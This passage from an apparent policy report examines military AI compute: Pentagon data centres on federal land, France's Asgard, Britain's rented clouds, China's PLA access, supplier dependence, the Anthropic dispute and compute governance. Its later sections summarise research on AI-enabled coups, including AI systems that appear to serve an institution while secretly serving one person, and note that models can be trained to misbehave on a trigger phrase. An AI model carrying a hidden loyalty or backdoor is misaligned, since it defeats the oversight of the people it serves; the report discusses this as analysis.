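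| SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | Depends on the contract | SpaceX, unless the Pentagon guarantees payment | Talks reported |

The unclear entries matter most for Solstice, because scientists may rely on it without owning it. They matter less for the Ohio campus, which the government may never have meant to use.

### Speed and public risk

Private developers do not have to wait for Congress to appropriate money. The Army selected Carlyle and CyrusOne a month after the deadline for proposals, while AI Arsenal went unfunded all year. CoStar describes federal land as a new source of sites that could help developers avoid the land shortages and slow approvals in established data-centre markets.

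Doran and colleagues, lawyers at Perkins Coie, are less optimistic. An agency that offers land has to consider its own needs, the environment and the interests of local people and tribes. State and federal rules still apply to the data centre and its power plant. They conclude that building on federal land may be too slow and difficult for an industry growing this fast. Fort Bliss supports both views, since selecting a developer took a month but negotiations and the environmental review have taken much longer.

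The better argument for private capital is that investors, rather than the government, would bear the risk of loss. If AI companies need less computing than they expect, Carlyle and its lenders will own the half-empty buildings. If newer chips make the original ones obsolete, the buyer of the original chips will take the loss. The government would also avoid paying to replace GPUs, which would cost about $4.4 billion a year for a fleet the size of AI Arsenal.

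But a downturn would still affect the Army. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Outleasing and Enhanced Use Leases* (2019) warns that a weak market can slow development and reduce the rent the military expects. A base that relied on the developer's power plant could also lose its backup electricity. The Army could reduce this risk by negotiating the right to take over the plant if the developer fails and by keeping its existing generators.

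### A weak claim on the GPUs

The most serious objection is that the military might not get the computing when it needs it. In a war, Carlyle's customers would still have contracts for their GPUs, and the Army would have only the share written into its own agreement.

The Pentagon could try to get more compute with a priority-rated order, since the Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods. It could place the same order with a commercial data centre in Virginia, so owning the land under the Fort Bliss site would add little to its ability to get compute this way. Ownership would help mainly if the Army already had a secure hall there with its own network connections, so that it could use extra GPUs without moving secret data off the base.

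Critics also object to tying up public land for so long. At Fort Bliss the effect on the military seems small, because 1,384 acres is little more than a thousandth of the base. A lease could restrict the Army more at Fort Hood, where 李 puts the available land at only 207 acres. The length of the lease matters more to nearby residents than the size of the base, because they could be living next to a data centre and a power plant for 50 years.

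In These Times calls AI companies "the new class of war profiteers" and argues that they benefit from federal land while nearby residents bear the damage. Developers build only if they expect a profit, so profit alone is not a good objection. A better test is whether the rent reflects everything the developer gains from the site.

The gain from building sooner could be much larger than the value of the land. If building on a base saved a year, the first 100 megawatts at Fort Bliss could be worth over $500 million more, based on the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of what a year's delay costs. If the land were worth $50,000 an acre, rent would total only $208 million over 50 years. An appraiser who valued the site as ordinary desert would leave most of the benefit with Carlyle. If building on federal land were no faster, much of this windfall would disappear, along with one of the main reasons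 to build there.

Nearby communities also have a claim to some of the gain. State and local governments can tax a tenant's interest in leased military land, but not the land itself. If the Army took ownership of the buildings to strengthen its claim on the computing, El Paso could lose that revenue.

The Army would get a better return from a percentage of the site's capacity than from a fixed number of GPUs, because its allotment would grow with the site. One per cent would be enough for about 530 GPUs in the first phase at Fort Bliss, and about 15,800 if the complex reached 3 gigawatts of computing.

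## How France, Britain and China provide compute for defence

France has bought its armed forces their own AI computer, which avoids dependence on GPUs owned by others. Britain has funded a civilian research computer, while its Ministry of Defence rents much of its computing from American companies. The Chinese state can use private data centres as well as its own, but outsiders can't tell how much of that capacity the armed forces use. None of the three has announced military spending on compute close to the Pentagon's $46 billion request.

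### France's classified computer

The French machine, Asgard, is at Mont-Valérien, a military site in Suresnes on the western edge of Paris. Its main user is AMIAD, the defence AI agency that the armed forces ministry set up in May 2024. The minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced the project that June (Ruitenberg, 2024, *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*). In October the ministry gave the contract to the French telecoms company Orange and HPE, the American company that finished El Capitan (Ministère des Armées, 2024).

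The ministry inaugurated Asgard on 4 September 2025, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), and expected it to be fully operational by the end of the year. France took 15 months to go from announcement to inauguration. It helped that the ministry already had a secure site and wanted only one machine.

France keeps Asgard's capacity secret. The ministry calls it the most powerful classified AI computer in Europe, which is hard to check because any rivals would be secret too. At a parliamentary hearing in January 2025, AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, said that retraining one large language model for defence in a roughly reasonable time would take the whole of the "current" computer (Theatrum Belli, *Audition du directeur de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)*, 2025). Asgard had not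 arrived yet, so he may have meant an older machine. If he meant Asgard, it probably has far fewer GPUs than the leading AI companies use for training. For example, a machine with 1,000 GPUs like Meta's would need almost two and a half years to do the work that Meta's 16,384 did in 54 days of training Llama 3.

The ministry did not announce a price either. France plans to spend about €2 billion on defence AI by 2030, but Rondepierre told the deputies that much of the money stays with existing weapons programmes. At $1.15 to the euro and the earlier cost of $106,000 per GPU, even the full €2 billion would buy about 22,000 GPUs, or 8 per cent of what AI Arsenal could buy. For comparison, Alice Recoque, a civilian French supercomputer for AI and research, will cost €554 million, according to AMD (2025).

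### Why Asgard is kept off outside networks

Asgard has no internet connection, and French citizens with security clearances maintain it. Lecornu said it was "unthinkable" to run AI on potentially classified material in a network that was not completely secure. Rondepierre said in an interview with the French Ministry of Defence that AMIAD had no large computer for AI work at the "secret" level before Asgard.

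In Teratec's *The Keys of the Digital World* (2025), Emmanuel Chiva of the ministry and Michaël Krajecki of AMIAD point out that military data is scarce and often comes from specialised sensors such as radar and sonar. Text from the internet can't replace it. Chiva and Krajecki also argue that public clouds depend on connectivity that is unrealistic in defence. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard new defense* adds that engineers can train models on raw recordings from operations instead of edited samples, which should make them more reliable in bad weather or rough seas.

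Rondepierre told the deputies that French secrecy rules still reflected the days of paper documents locked in safes. Intelligence, tactical and logistics data sat in separate systems with different classifications, and finding ways to combine it was AMIAD's main challenge for 2025. Until AMIAD succeeds, some of Asgard's capacity may be of little use. In Singh and Sengupta's model, compute does little to increase a country's control over its AI models when usable data is scarce.

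Lecornu said that other ministries and French defence companies would get computing time on Asgard, following the model that France's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) used in the 1960s. Sharing should keep the GPUs busier, although outside users will need clearances and a way to bring their data in. The CEA has run a shared centre for classified defence work since 2022. Its machine has 49,152 conventional processor cores and delivers about 2 petaflops, according to the CEA, so it could not take over much AI work if Asgard failed. Army Recognition contrasts France's single secure site with the more dispersed American system. A single site is easier to control, but one fire or missile could disable the whole system.

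AMIAD also belongs to AI Factory France, a civilian partnership centred on the Jean Zay supercomputer, according to CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer*. Doing unclassified work there would free Asgard for classified work.

### France's dependence on American suppliers

The French ministry owns Asgard, but an American company helped to build it. Rondepierre said France had to buy its GPUs from Nvidia, and that officials were discussing the problem at the finance ministry and the president's office.

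France has since renationalised Bull, a French supercomputer manufacturer, according to Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. Kelly also reports that Bull won the €387 million European contract for Lumi-AI in September 2026. A future Asgard could therefore come from a state-owned manufacturer. But Bull does not make GPUs to rival Nvidia's. Alice Recoque, which Bull's former parent Atos won the contract to build, will use processors and GPUs from AMD, another American company.

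AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle l’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* reports that France has designated defence AI an essential security interest, and that the ministry must control it from design to deployment. France can come closer to that level of control with models than with chips. AMIAD works with the French AI company Mistral, checks outside models for security problems, and is hiring engineers who could build models if foreign developers stopped publishing theirs. It had 105 staff at the start of 2025 and aimed for 300 by 2026.

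Rondepierre was more open about replacement costs than the Pentagon has been about AI Arsenal. He warned the deputies that the new machine would be obsolete within a few years and that France needed to plan for continued investment. He also admitted that Artemis, an earlier military data and AI programme he designed in 2015, had probably come too soon for the technology, which is also a risk when buying hardware early.

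### Britain's public computer and rented clouds

Britain's largest public AI computer is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, draws about 5 megawatts and cost £225 million, or roughly £41,000 per GPU. HPE, which also built Asgard, built the machine. The government paid for it and the university runs it, mainly for researchers, so it is closer to a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory than to a military computer.

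The British government plans to expand its public research compute twentyfold by 2030. At Isambard-AI's efficiency, that would take about 100 megawatts, a sixth of what AI Arsenal would need, though newer GPUs should reduce the figure. The plan would be a big change for British researchers, but it would not close the gap with the leading AI companies. Twentyfold growth over five years is a factor of about 1.8 a year, while Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that the cost of leading AI models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year.

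The expansion is not meant for the armed forces either. The Ministry of Defence could use public machines for unclassified research, but secret work would need a separate, accredited system. The ministry does own some supercomputers through the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains British nuclear warheads. These machines mainly simulate physics, like their counterparts at Livermore. In 2020 the establishment ordered a machine with a capacity of about 7 petaflops.

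For most other computing, the ministry relies on companies. It was one of the first customers of Microsoft's British data centres in 2016. In 2021 the intelligence agencies chose Amazon to host secret material, and the Financial Times reported that the deal would also support the armed forces in joint operations. In September 2025 the ministry announced a £400 million contract with Google for a cloud that can run without a connection to the internet or to Google's other data centres. The contract is worth nearly twice what Isambard-AI cost, though it also pays for software, storage and support. The ministry does not appear to publish how many GPUs it owns or rents, so we cannot compare its AI capacity with Asgard's.

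Renting lets the ministry draw on companies with far larger engineering teams than its own, but it also exposes the ministry to US government decisions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered an AI developer, Anthropic, to get a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

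An isolated cloud gives some protection against this. If the ministry has a model's weights on machines in Britain, nobody abroad can switch it off over the internet, although updates and technical support could still stop. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend roughly this approach for countries outside the United States and China. They think most states can control inference, data and how they use models, but can't train models at the pace of the leading companies. They also advise keeping open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, as a backup.

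### The Chinese military's access to compute

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have long experience of building computers. Their National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2015. A civilian state centre in Guangzhou runs the machine and civilians have used it, so its military origin does not show how much of its time went to military work.

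Procurement notices give a partial view of what the PLA buys. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified 97 AI chips in purchasing records from 2020, nearly all of them designed by American companies. CSET later examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers that won at least two contracts were companies with no declared state ownership. Reuters reported in October 2025 that PLA buyers were still seeking Nvidia chips but increasingly asked for Huawei's.

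These records show who supplies the PLA more clearly than they show how much compute it has. They leave out secret purchases, and a contract for an AI service may not mention the chips that run it. The PLA can also use data centres it does not own. A 2010 law lets the Chinese state requisition civilian property for national defence. This gives the government a much stronger legal claim than the US Army would have on Carlyle's customers at Fort Bliss. The PLA would still have to secure a requisitioned data centre and connect it to its own networks before using it for secret work.

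Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its servers draw 170 megawatts and have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 15 times the computing power of Isambard-AI, and about an eighth of what AI Arsenal would have if it bought GB300s. A separate Epoch AI analysis in November 2026 put Horinger at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

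Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger is uncertain because it is based partly on satellite images. Its analysts looked for finished buildings, moving cooling fans, water vapour and parked cars, and combined these signs with company statements and figures on chip supply. They expect the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Nothing on Epoch AI's page connects the site with the PLA.

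Little is known about the military share of China's AI compute. The public record does not rule out the PLA using as little as 1 per cent or as much as 10 per cent. Official figures put the national total at 788 exaflops in June 2025 (Tao 2025, *China's AI compute centers*), which equals about 800,000 H100s. One per cent of that would be somewhat more than Isambard-AI has, and 10 per cent would be about as much as the whole of Horinger has.

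### What China's own chips cost it

Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, so the United States cannot stop it from operating by refusing to sell replacements. But the chips are much less efficient, so Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts to match one H100, nearly three times as much as a GB300 needs for the same amount of simple arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates the site's cost at $6.4 billion, but its estimate is about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction. The cost therefore seems to have been calculated from the power estimate, which makes it weak evidence of what Chinese chips cost.

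Huawei also can't make enough AI chips. Each chip needs fast memory stacked close to it, and China produces little of this memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output of computing power would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The shortage probably affects Chinese companies more than the PLA, because the state can give military users priority.

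### What a modest budget can secure

| System | Owner | Size | Cost | Chips | Use for defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgard | French armed forces ministry | Secret | Not announced | Nvidia | Dedicated, shared with defence companies |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, with state funding | 5,448 GPUs, about 5 MW | £225 million | Nvidia | Mainly civilian research |
| Google cloud for the Ministry of Defence | Unclear | Not announced | £400 million | Not announced | Dedicated |
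| Horinger | Huawei | About 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 MW | About $6.4 billion | Huawei | Unknown |

For a few hundred million euros, a medium-sized country could buy a secure computer large enough to fine-tune models on secret data and run them for many users. The computer could not train a model to compete with those of the leading companies, but most military work does not require that. It may therefore meet most of an army's needs if the country can get good models from elsewhere. Extra money would probably be better spent on skilled staff and well-organised data than on thousands more GPUs.

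Owning foreign chips protects a country from a supply cutoff only for a time. If the United States stopped selling GPUs to France, Asgard would keep working, but France would struggle to repair, expand or eventually replace it. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying chips for a planned upgrade to China's Tianhe-2. The Chinese designers had to develop their own, and the upgraded machine did not enter the TOP500 ranking until 2018.

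A country can keep a cluster running longer by stocking spare GPUs. At the fault rate Meta recorded, and if half of the faults need a new GPU, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would use about 45 spares a year. A stock of 135 would last three years and add about 13 per cent to the number of GPUs bought. That would be a reasonable precaution for a machine like Asgard, though the GPUs would still become obsolete.

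## Dependence on suppliers and the state's share of compute

The United States is less exposed than France to a foreign supplier, because Nvidia is an American company that Washington can regulate. But the Pentagon would still rely on private companies for new GPUs, software, repairs and models. Its AI Arsenal, if fully funded, would hold only about 2 per cent of the AI compute now running in the country. If suppliers stopped cooperating, most of the Pentagon's GPUs would keep working for years, but it could much sooner lose the best models and the staff who run its data centres.

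### The share of installed compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. A GB300 GPU counts as about 2.5, so AI Arsenal's 253,000 GPUs would equal roughly 630,000 H100s. The measure is imperfect because chips with the same peak speed can perform differently in practice.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests about 42 million by the end of 2026. The table takes the American share from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), who report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States.

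| Date | Running worldwide | Running in the US | AI Arsenal as a share of the world | AI Arsenal as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 16 million | 11.5 million | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| End of 2026 | 42 million | 30 million | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| End of 2027, at the same growth | 108 million | 78 million | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The last row is the most realistic, since Congress has funded nothing and the buildings do not exist. If the Pentagon bought its GPUs a year later, it would get about 30 per cent more computing power for its money, and its share of American computing power at the end of 2027 would be about 1.1 per cent.

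The world's total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that new chips take one quarter to install. If they take two, AI Arsenal's American share at the end of 2026 rises to 2.8 per cent. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) suggest a lower share, because they imply that the world already had about 44 million H100-equivalents in July, though that count may include unfinished sites.

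AI Arsenal would have about as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025:

| Holder | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Mostly owned or rented |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | Owned |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Owned |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million | Rented |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Owned |
| AI Arsenal, if built | 0.63 million | Owned |

Google and Meta use much of their compute for advertising, search and cloud customers. The AI developers have also grown quickly since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic alone paid almost $10 billion for compute and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would spend AI Arsenal's whole budget in about nine months.

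Including other federal machines would not raise the government's share much. If the 110,000 GPUs in the Energy Department's Solstice and Equinox are about as fast as GB300s, adding them would bring the total to 3 per cent of American compute. That could still be enough for the military, which does not have hundreds of millions of users to serve.

### What fails when a supplier stops cooperating

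The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Dependence | What the owner would lose | How long installed machines would keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chip designs | New GPUs and engineering help | Three to six years |
| Chip factories and memory makers | New GPUs from almost any designer | Three to six years |
| Firmware and drivers | Security fixes and support for new models | Years with existing models, perhaps one or two with new ones |
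| Spare parts | Repairs | About 95% of GPUs left after one year, 79% after five |
| Cleared operators | Daily running of the site | Days or weeks |

Nvidia shipped 65.5 per cent of the compute from the five largest chip designers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came second with about 22 per cent, and AMD and Amazon had 5 per cent each. Nvidia's position also depends on CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its GPUs. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* finds that chip start-ups are settling into niches and have not ended CUDA's dominance. The El Capitan supercomputer runs on AMD chips, so government laboratories can manage without Nvidia, but they had years to prepare their software.

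Nvidia is unlikely to refuse the Pentagon outright, since the government could place rated orders, which Nvidia would normally have to accept. Nvidia is more likely to end support for an old GPU while the Pentagon is still waiting for money to replace it. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years.

Switching to another chip designer would not help if the factories stopped, because AMD, Google and Amazon rely on largely the same ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory in the chips. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US takes over 70 per cent of global AI compute") that companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. A war over Taiwan could therefore cut off replacements just when the Pentagon needed more GPUs. Its best reserve would then be the 30 million H100-equivalents already in the United States, nearly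 50 times as much as AI Arsenal. It could try to get some of that capacity through rated orders for computing services.

Without spare parts, a fleet of GPUs would shrink slowly. At the fault rate Meta recorded, and if half of the faults needed a new GPU, a fleet of 253,000 would lose about 11,500 in the first year and still have around 200,000 after five. Technicians could keep other equipment running by taking pumps, cables and power supplies from dead cabinets. Real losses could be greater, because old GPUs may fail more often than the fairly new ones Meta used.

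On an isolated network, GPUs would keep working with existing versions of their firmware (the basic software stored on a GPU board) and drivers (the programs through which the operating system controls the GPU). However, Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed, so the Pentagon could not write its own security fixes for the firmware. New models may also need newer drivers. The Pentagon should buy software licences that do not expire and keep copies of every version it has approved.

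The state depends most urgently on the operators. A data centre can run for weeks with a few broken GPUs, but if a cooling pump fails and nobody repairs it, operators or automatic controls have to shut down the hall within minutes. Replacements would need about eight months to get top-secret clearances. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares the companies that now sell "sovereign" AI to governments with the Western companies that once controlled Middle Eastern oil. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, British technicians left the Abadan refinery, and a boycott kept most Iranian oil off the market.

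The comparison fits a small country buying from Nvidia better than it fits the Pentagon, which can regulate its suppliers and has many contractors to choose from. The Pentagon could still lose a site's staff in a contract dispute or a bankruptcy. It should write contracts that let the site's workers transfer to a new operator, and have enough government engineers to keep the cooling and power running in the meantime.

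### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with an AI model. Owning more GPUs would not have settled it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused.

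On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

The government had made two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a 2018 law about security in federal purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

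According to the law firm, the majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to almost any company that trains and updates a closed model, including those that agreed to the "any lawful use" term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that the department had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the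 executive. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

If the Pentagon had held Claude's weights on its own isolated GPUs, Anthropic could not have switched the model off. A company that sues the federal government over a contract can generally get compensation but not a court order forcing the government to stop, so the Pentagon could have kept that version running for years. But Anthropic could have withheld new versions, and the model might still have refused some tasks because of its training. To change that, the Pentagon would have had to retrain it, possibly without Anthropic's help.

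In the event, the Pentagon ended the relationship, and it could do so because it had other suppliers. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported that its agreements in May covered Nvidia, Google and SpaceX, among others. The decision had a drawback, though. In November the former supplier's model, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, with 174 points against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Bogaart and colleagues report.

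### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model would avoid such disputes, because the Pentagon could run it without the developer's continued cooperation. Grogan cites the Anthropic designation as evidence that governments will not let company policies govern military AI.

The drawback of open-weight models is that they are behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap of six to seven months in hacking and cyber defence.

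A few months can make a large difference on hard tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July. On a simulated company network where a full break-in takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 typically completed 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the break-in once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. These results count against Grogan's claim in March that open models had already reached the frontier.

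Many military tasks are easier than this. A model that was among the best six months ago can still summarise reports or plan deliveries, and military users often run older models anyway because security approval is slow. The hardware needs are also modest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would only just fit in the memory of ten GB300 GPUs.

The best open models are Chinese, which is a bigger problem. A developer could train a model to behave badly when it sees a particular phrase, and testers have no reliable way to rule this out. The Pentagon would probably refuse to run a Chinese model on a secret network, so its realistic fallback is an American model about six months behind. Companies can also stop publishing their weights. The Pentagon should therefore download each good American model when it is released, fine-tune it on military data and get it approved before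 a dispute with a supplier begins.

### Nvidia's gift to the Naval Postgraduate School

In July 2026 Nvidia gave an AI supercomputer to the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in California. *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the machine as a single cabinet with 72 GPUs. Staff and students will use it for teaching and research, including weather prediction. One unconfirmed estimate put its value at about $15 million, but buyers paid about $5 million for a similar cabinet without storage or installation.

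Nvidia made the gift through the school's charitable foundation, so there was no competitive bidding. The gift is tiny compared with the $19.2 billion that AI Arsenal might spend on equipment. But officers who learn on Nvidia's hardware and software may prefer them later, when they write requirements or choose between bids. Software companies have long given universities free products partly for this reason.

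There is no public evidence that the gift has influenced a purchase, and the school gets a machine it might have waited years for Congress to fund. Refusing such gifts would be excessive. The school could instead give students access to AMD or Google chips as well, and make sure that people involved in accepting the gift do not judge Nvidia's bids.

### Crowding out universities and companies

AI chips and data-centre space are scarce enough for a large government order to affect other buyers. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and Cawley's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that customers take new data-centre space as soon as it is built.

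AI Arsenal would equal about 2.4 per cent of the compute that came into service worldwide in 2026. If supply is fixed and a 1 per cent rise in price reduces other customers' purchases by 1 per cent, prices would rise by about 2.4 per cent for a year. A university that spends $1 million on GPU time would then lose about $24,000 worth of computing. GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026, and a rise of that size costs the same university about $230,000 worth. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause of that rise.

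The effect of AI Arsenal could be even smaller, because the Pentagon would need to rent fewer GPUs from cloud companies, which could offer them to others. If the Pentagon used priority ratings, other buyers would mainly face delays of a week or two.

Crowding out would be worse in smaller markets. A 100-megawatt military site could use up a whole district's spare grid capacity, and a university or factory that also needs a connection might then wait years for new lines. Security-cleared technicians and specialists in radio shielding are also scarce, and the intelligence agencies and their contractors need them. Building the sites in stages, in places with spare power, would ease both problems.

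### Support for rival suppliers and research

A public buyer can also make the market more competitive. In 2017 the Department of Energy awarded six American companies, including AMD and Nvidia, $258 million to develop technology for its next generation of supercomputers. Its later order for El Capitan gave AMD a demanding customer and paid for work on software that others could use.

The Pentagon could have a similar effect. An order for a quarter of AI Arsenal's compute would equal about 70 per cent of what AMD shipped in the last quarter of 2025, but only 5 per cent of what Nvidia shipped, so it would matter far more to AMD. Buying from AMD would give the Pentagon a second source of GPUs and drivers, and more bargaining power with Nvidia.

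Two kinds of GPU would also mean two stocks of spare parts and extra software work, and programs written for one might not run well on the other. These drawbacks would be acceptable for a fleet of 250,000 GPUs, though probably not for one of a few thousand. Using two kinds of GPU would not reduce the dependence on Taiwan.

The Pentagon could lend spare capacity to researchers, but only if it plans for this from the start, because universities can't use GPUs on a classified network. If it put a tenth of AI Arsenal in an unclassified building, about 25,000 GPUs would be available for research in quiet periods, more than four times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI has. The military could take the GPUs back in a crisis, so the arrangement would suit long calculations that can stop and resume. A hospital or a company would need something more dependable.

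## Who commands the compute

A leader with enough AI compute could get work done without persuading as many people to do it. Any government would find that useful, but it could also help a leader evade the limits on the office. AI Arsenal would hold only about 2 per cent of American compute, far too little to give a president control of the country's AI. But a small fraction of its GPUs could search data on the whole population, so the rules on what the Pentagon may do with them matter more than how many it owns.

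American law already sets some limits, the strongest being Congress's control of funding. Researchers have proposed extra safeguards for large holdings of compute, but Congress has enacted few of them in any form and apparently none specifically for the Pentagon's AI data centres.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute a practical means of controlling AI. Outsiders can detect it, because a large cluster needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Its owner can exclude others from using it, whereas nobody can reliably take back a data set or a model once copies have spread. Inspectors can measure it by counting chips and looking up their speed. It also comes from very few suppliers. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using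 machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build.

A government can use control over compute to see who can train a powerful model, to steer it towards some projects and away from others, and to cut off a developer's supply as punishment for breaking the rules. Sastry and colleagues call these capacities visibility, allocation and enforcement. A regulator needs legal powers for all three, but a government that owns the compute can tell its staff what to run.

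The same paper lists many dangers. Central control over an important resource has helped past governments to suppress dissent and entrench inequality, and has often led to bad economic decisions. The paper, whose authors disagree about which policies are desirable, recommends controls only on industrial-scale AI compute. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips in 2022, so such controls would not affect ordinary computers.

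Restricting other people's compute also achieves less as algorithms improve. Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, though they need more to build the best model. A government that controlled most compute could decide who had the best models, but not who had models as good as those of a few years ago. Better algorithms do not limit what it could do with its own compute, because tasks such as searching millions of messages do not require the best model.

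### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this dependence by doing those people's jobs. They use "coup" broadly, to include cases where an elected leader gradually dismantles the checks on the office as well as sudden seizures of power by force.

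"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risks. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone could build systems that appear to serve an institution but secretly serve one person. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The risks reinforce one another. For example, exclusive access would leave outside auditors with weaker AI, so they would struggle to find a hidden loyalty.

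Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run the equivalent of between 1 million and 10 billion human workers. The range is so wide because estimates of the computing done by a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. The same method gives a figure for AI Arsenal:

630,000 H100-equivalents × 2 × 10^15 operations per second × 40% utilisation ≈ 5 × 10^20 operations per second

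Dividing the fleet's computing power by the two estimates for the brain gives the equivalent of between 5,000 and 50 million people working around the clock. The Pentagon has nearly 3 million people, including reservists. AI Arsenal could therefore staff a few headquarters at the low end or replace the whole department many times over at the high end, so the calculation does little to settle whether the fleet is dangerous.

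It also assumes AI that beats top human experts while using no more computation than a brain. In April 2025 the paper described this as well beyond existing systems. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the argument still requires systems that can replace officials and soldiers altogether, which is much harder than helping them work faster.

### Which refusals ownership would remove

Many people and institutions can currently refuse to help with an improper use of military AI. The table compares their position when the Pentagon rents its AI and when it owns the GPUs and a copy of the model's weights.

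| Who might refuse | Pentagon rents | Pentagon owns GPUs and holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Can decline new work and sometimes suspend service | Has no say |
| AI developer | Can set terms of use and withdraw access | Can withhold new versions only |
| Data-centre staff | Can resign or report abuse | Can resign or report abuse |
| Officers, analysts and government lawyers | Can refuse unlawful orders | Can refuse unlawful orders, until AI does their work |
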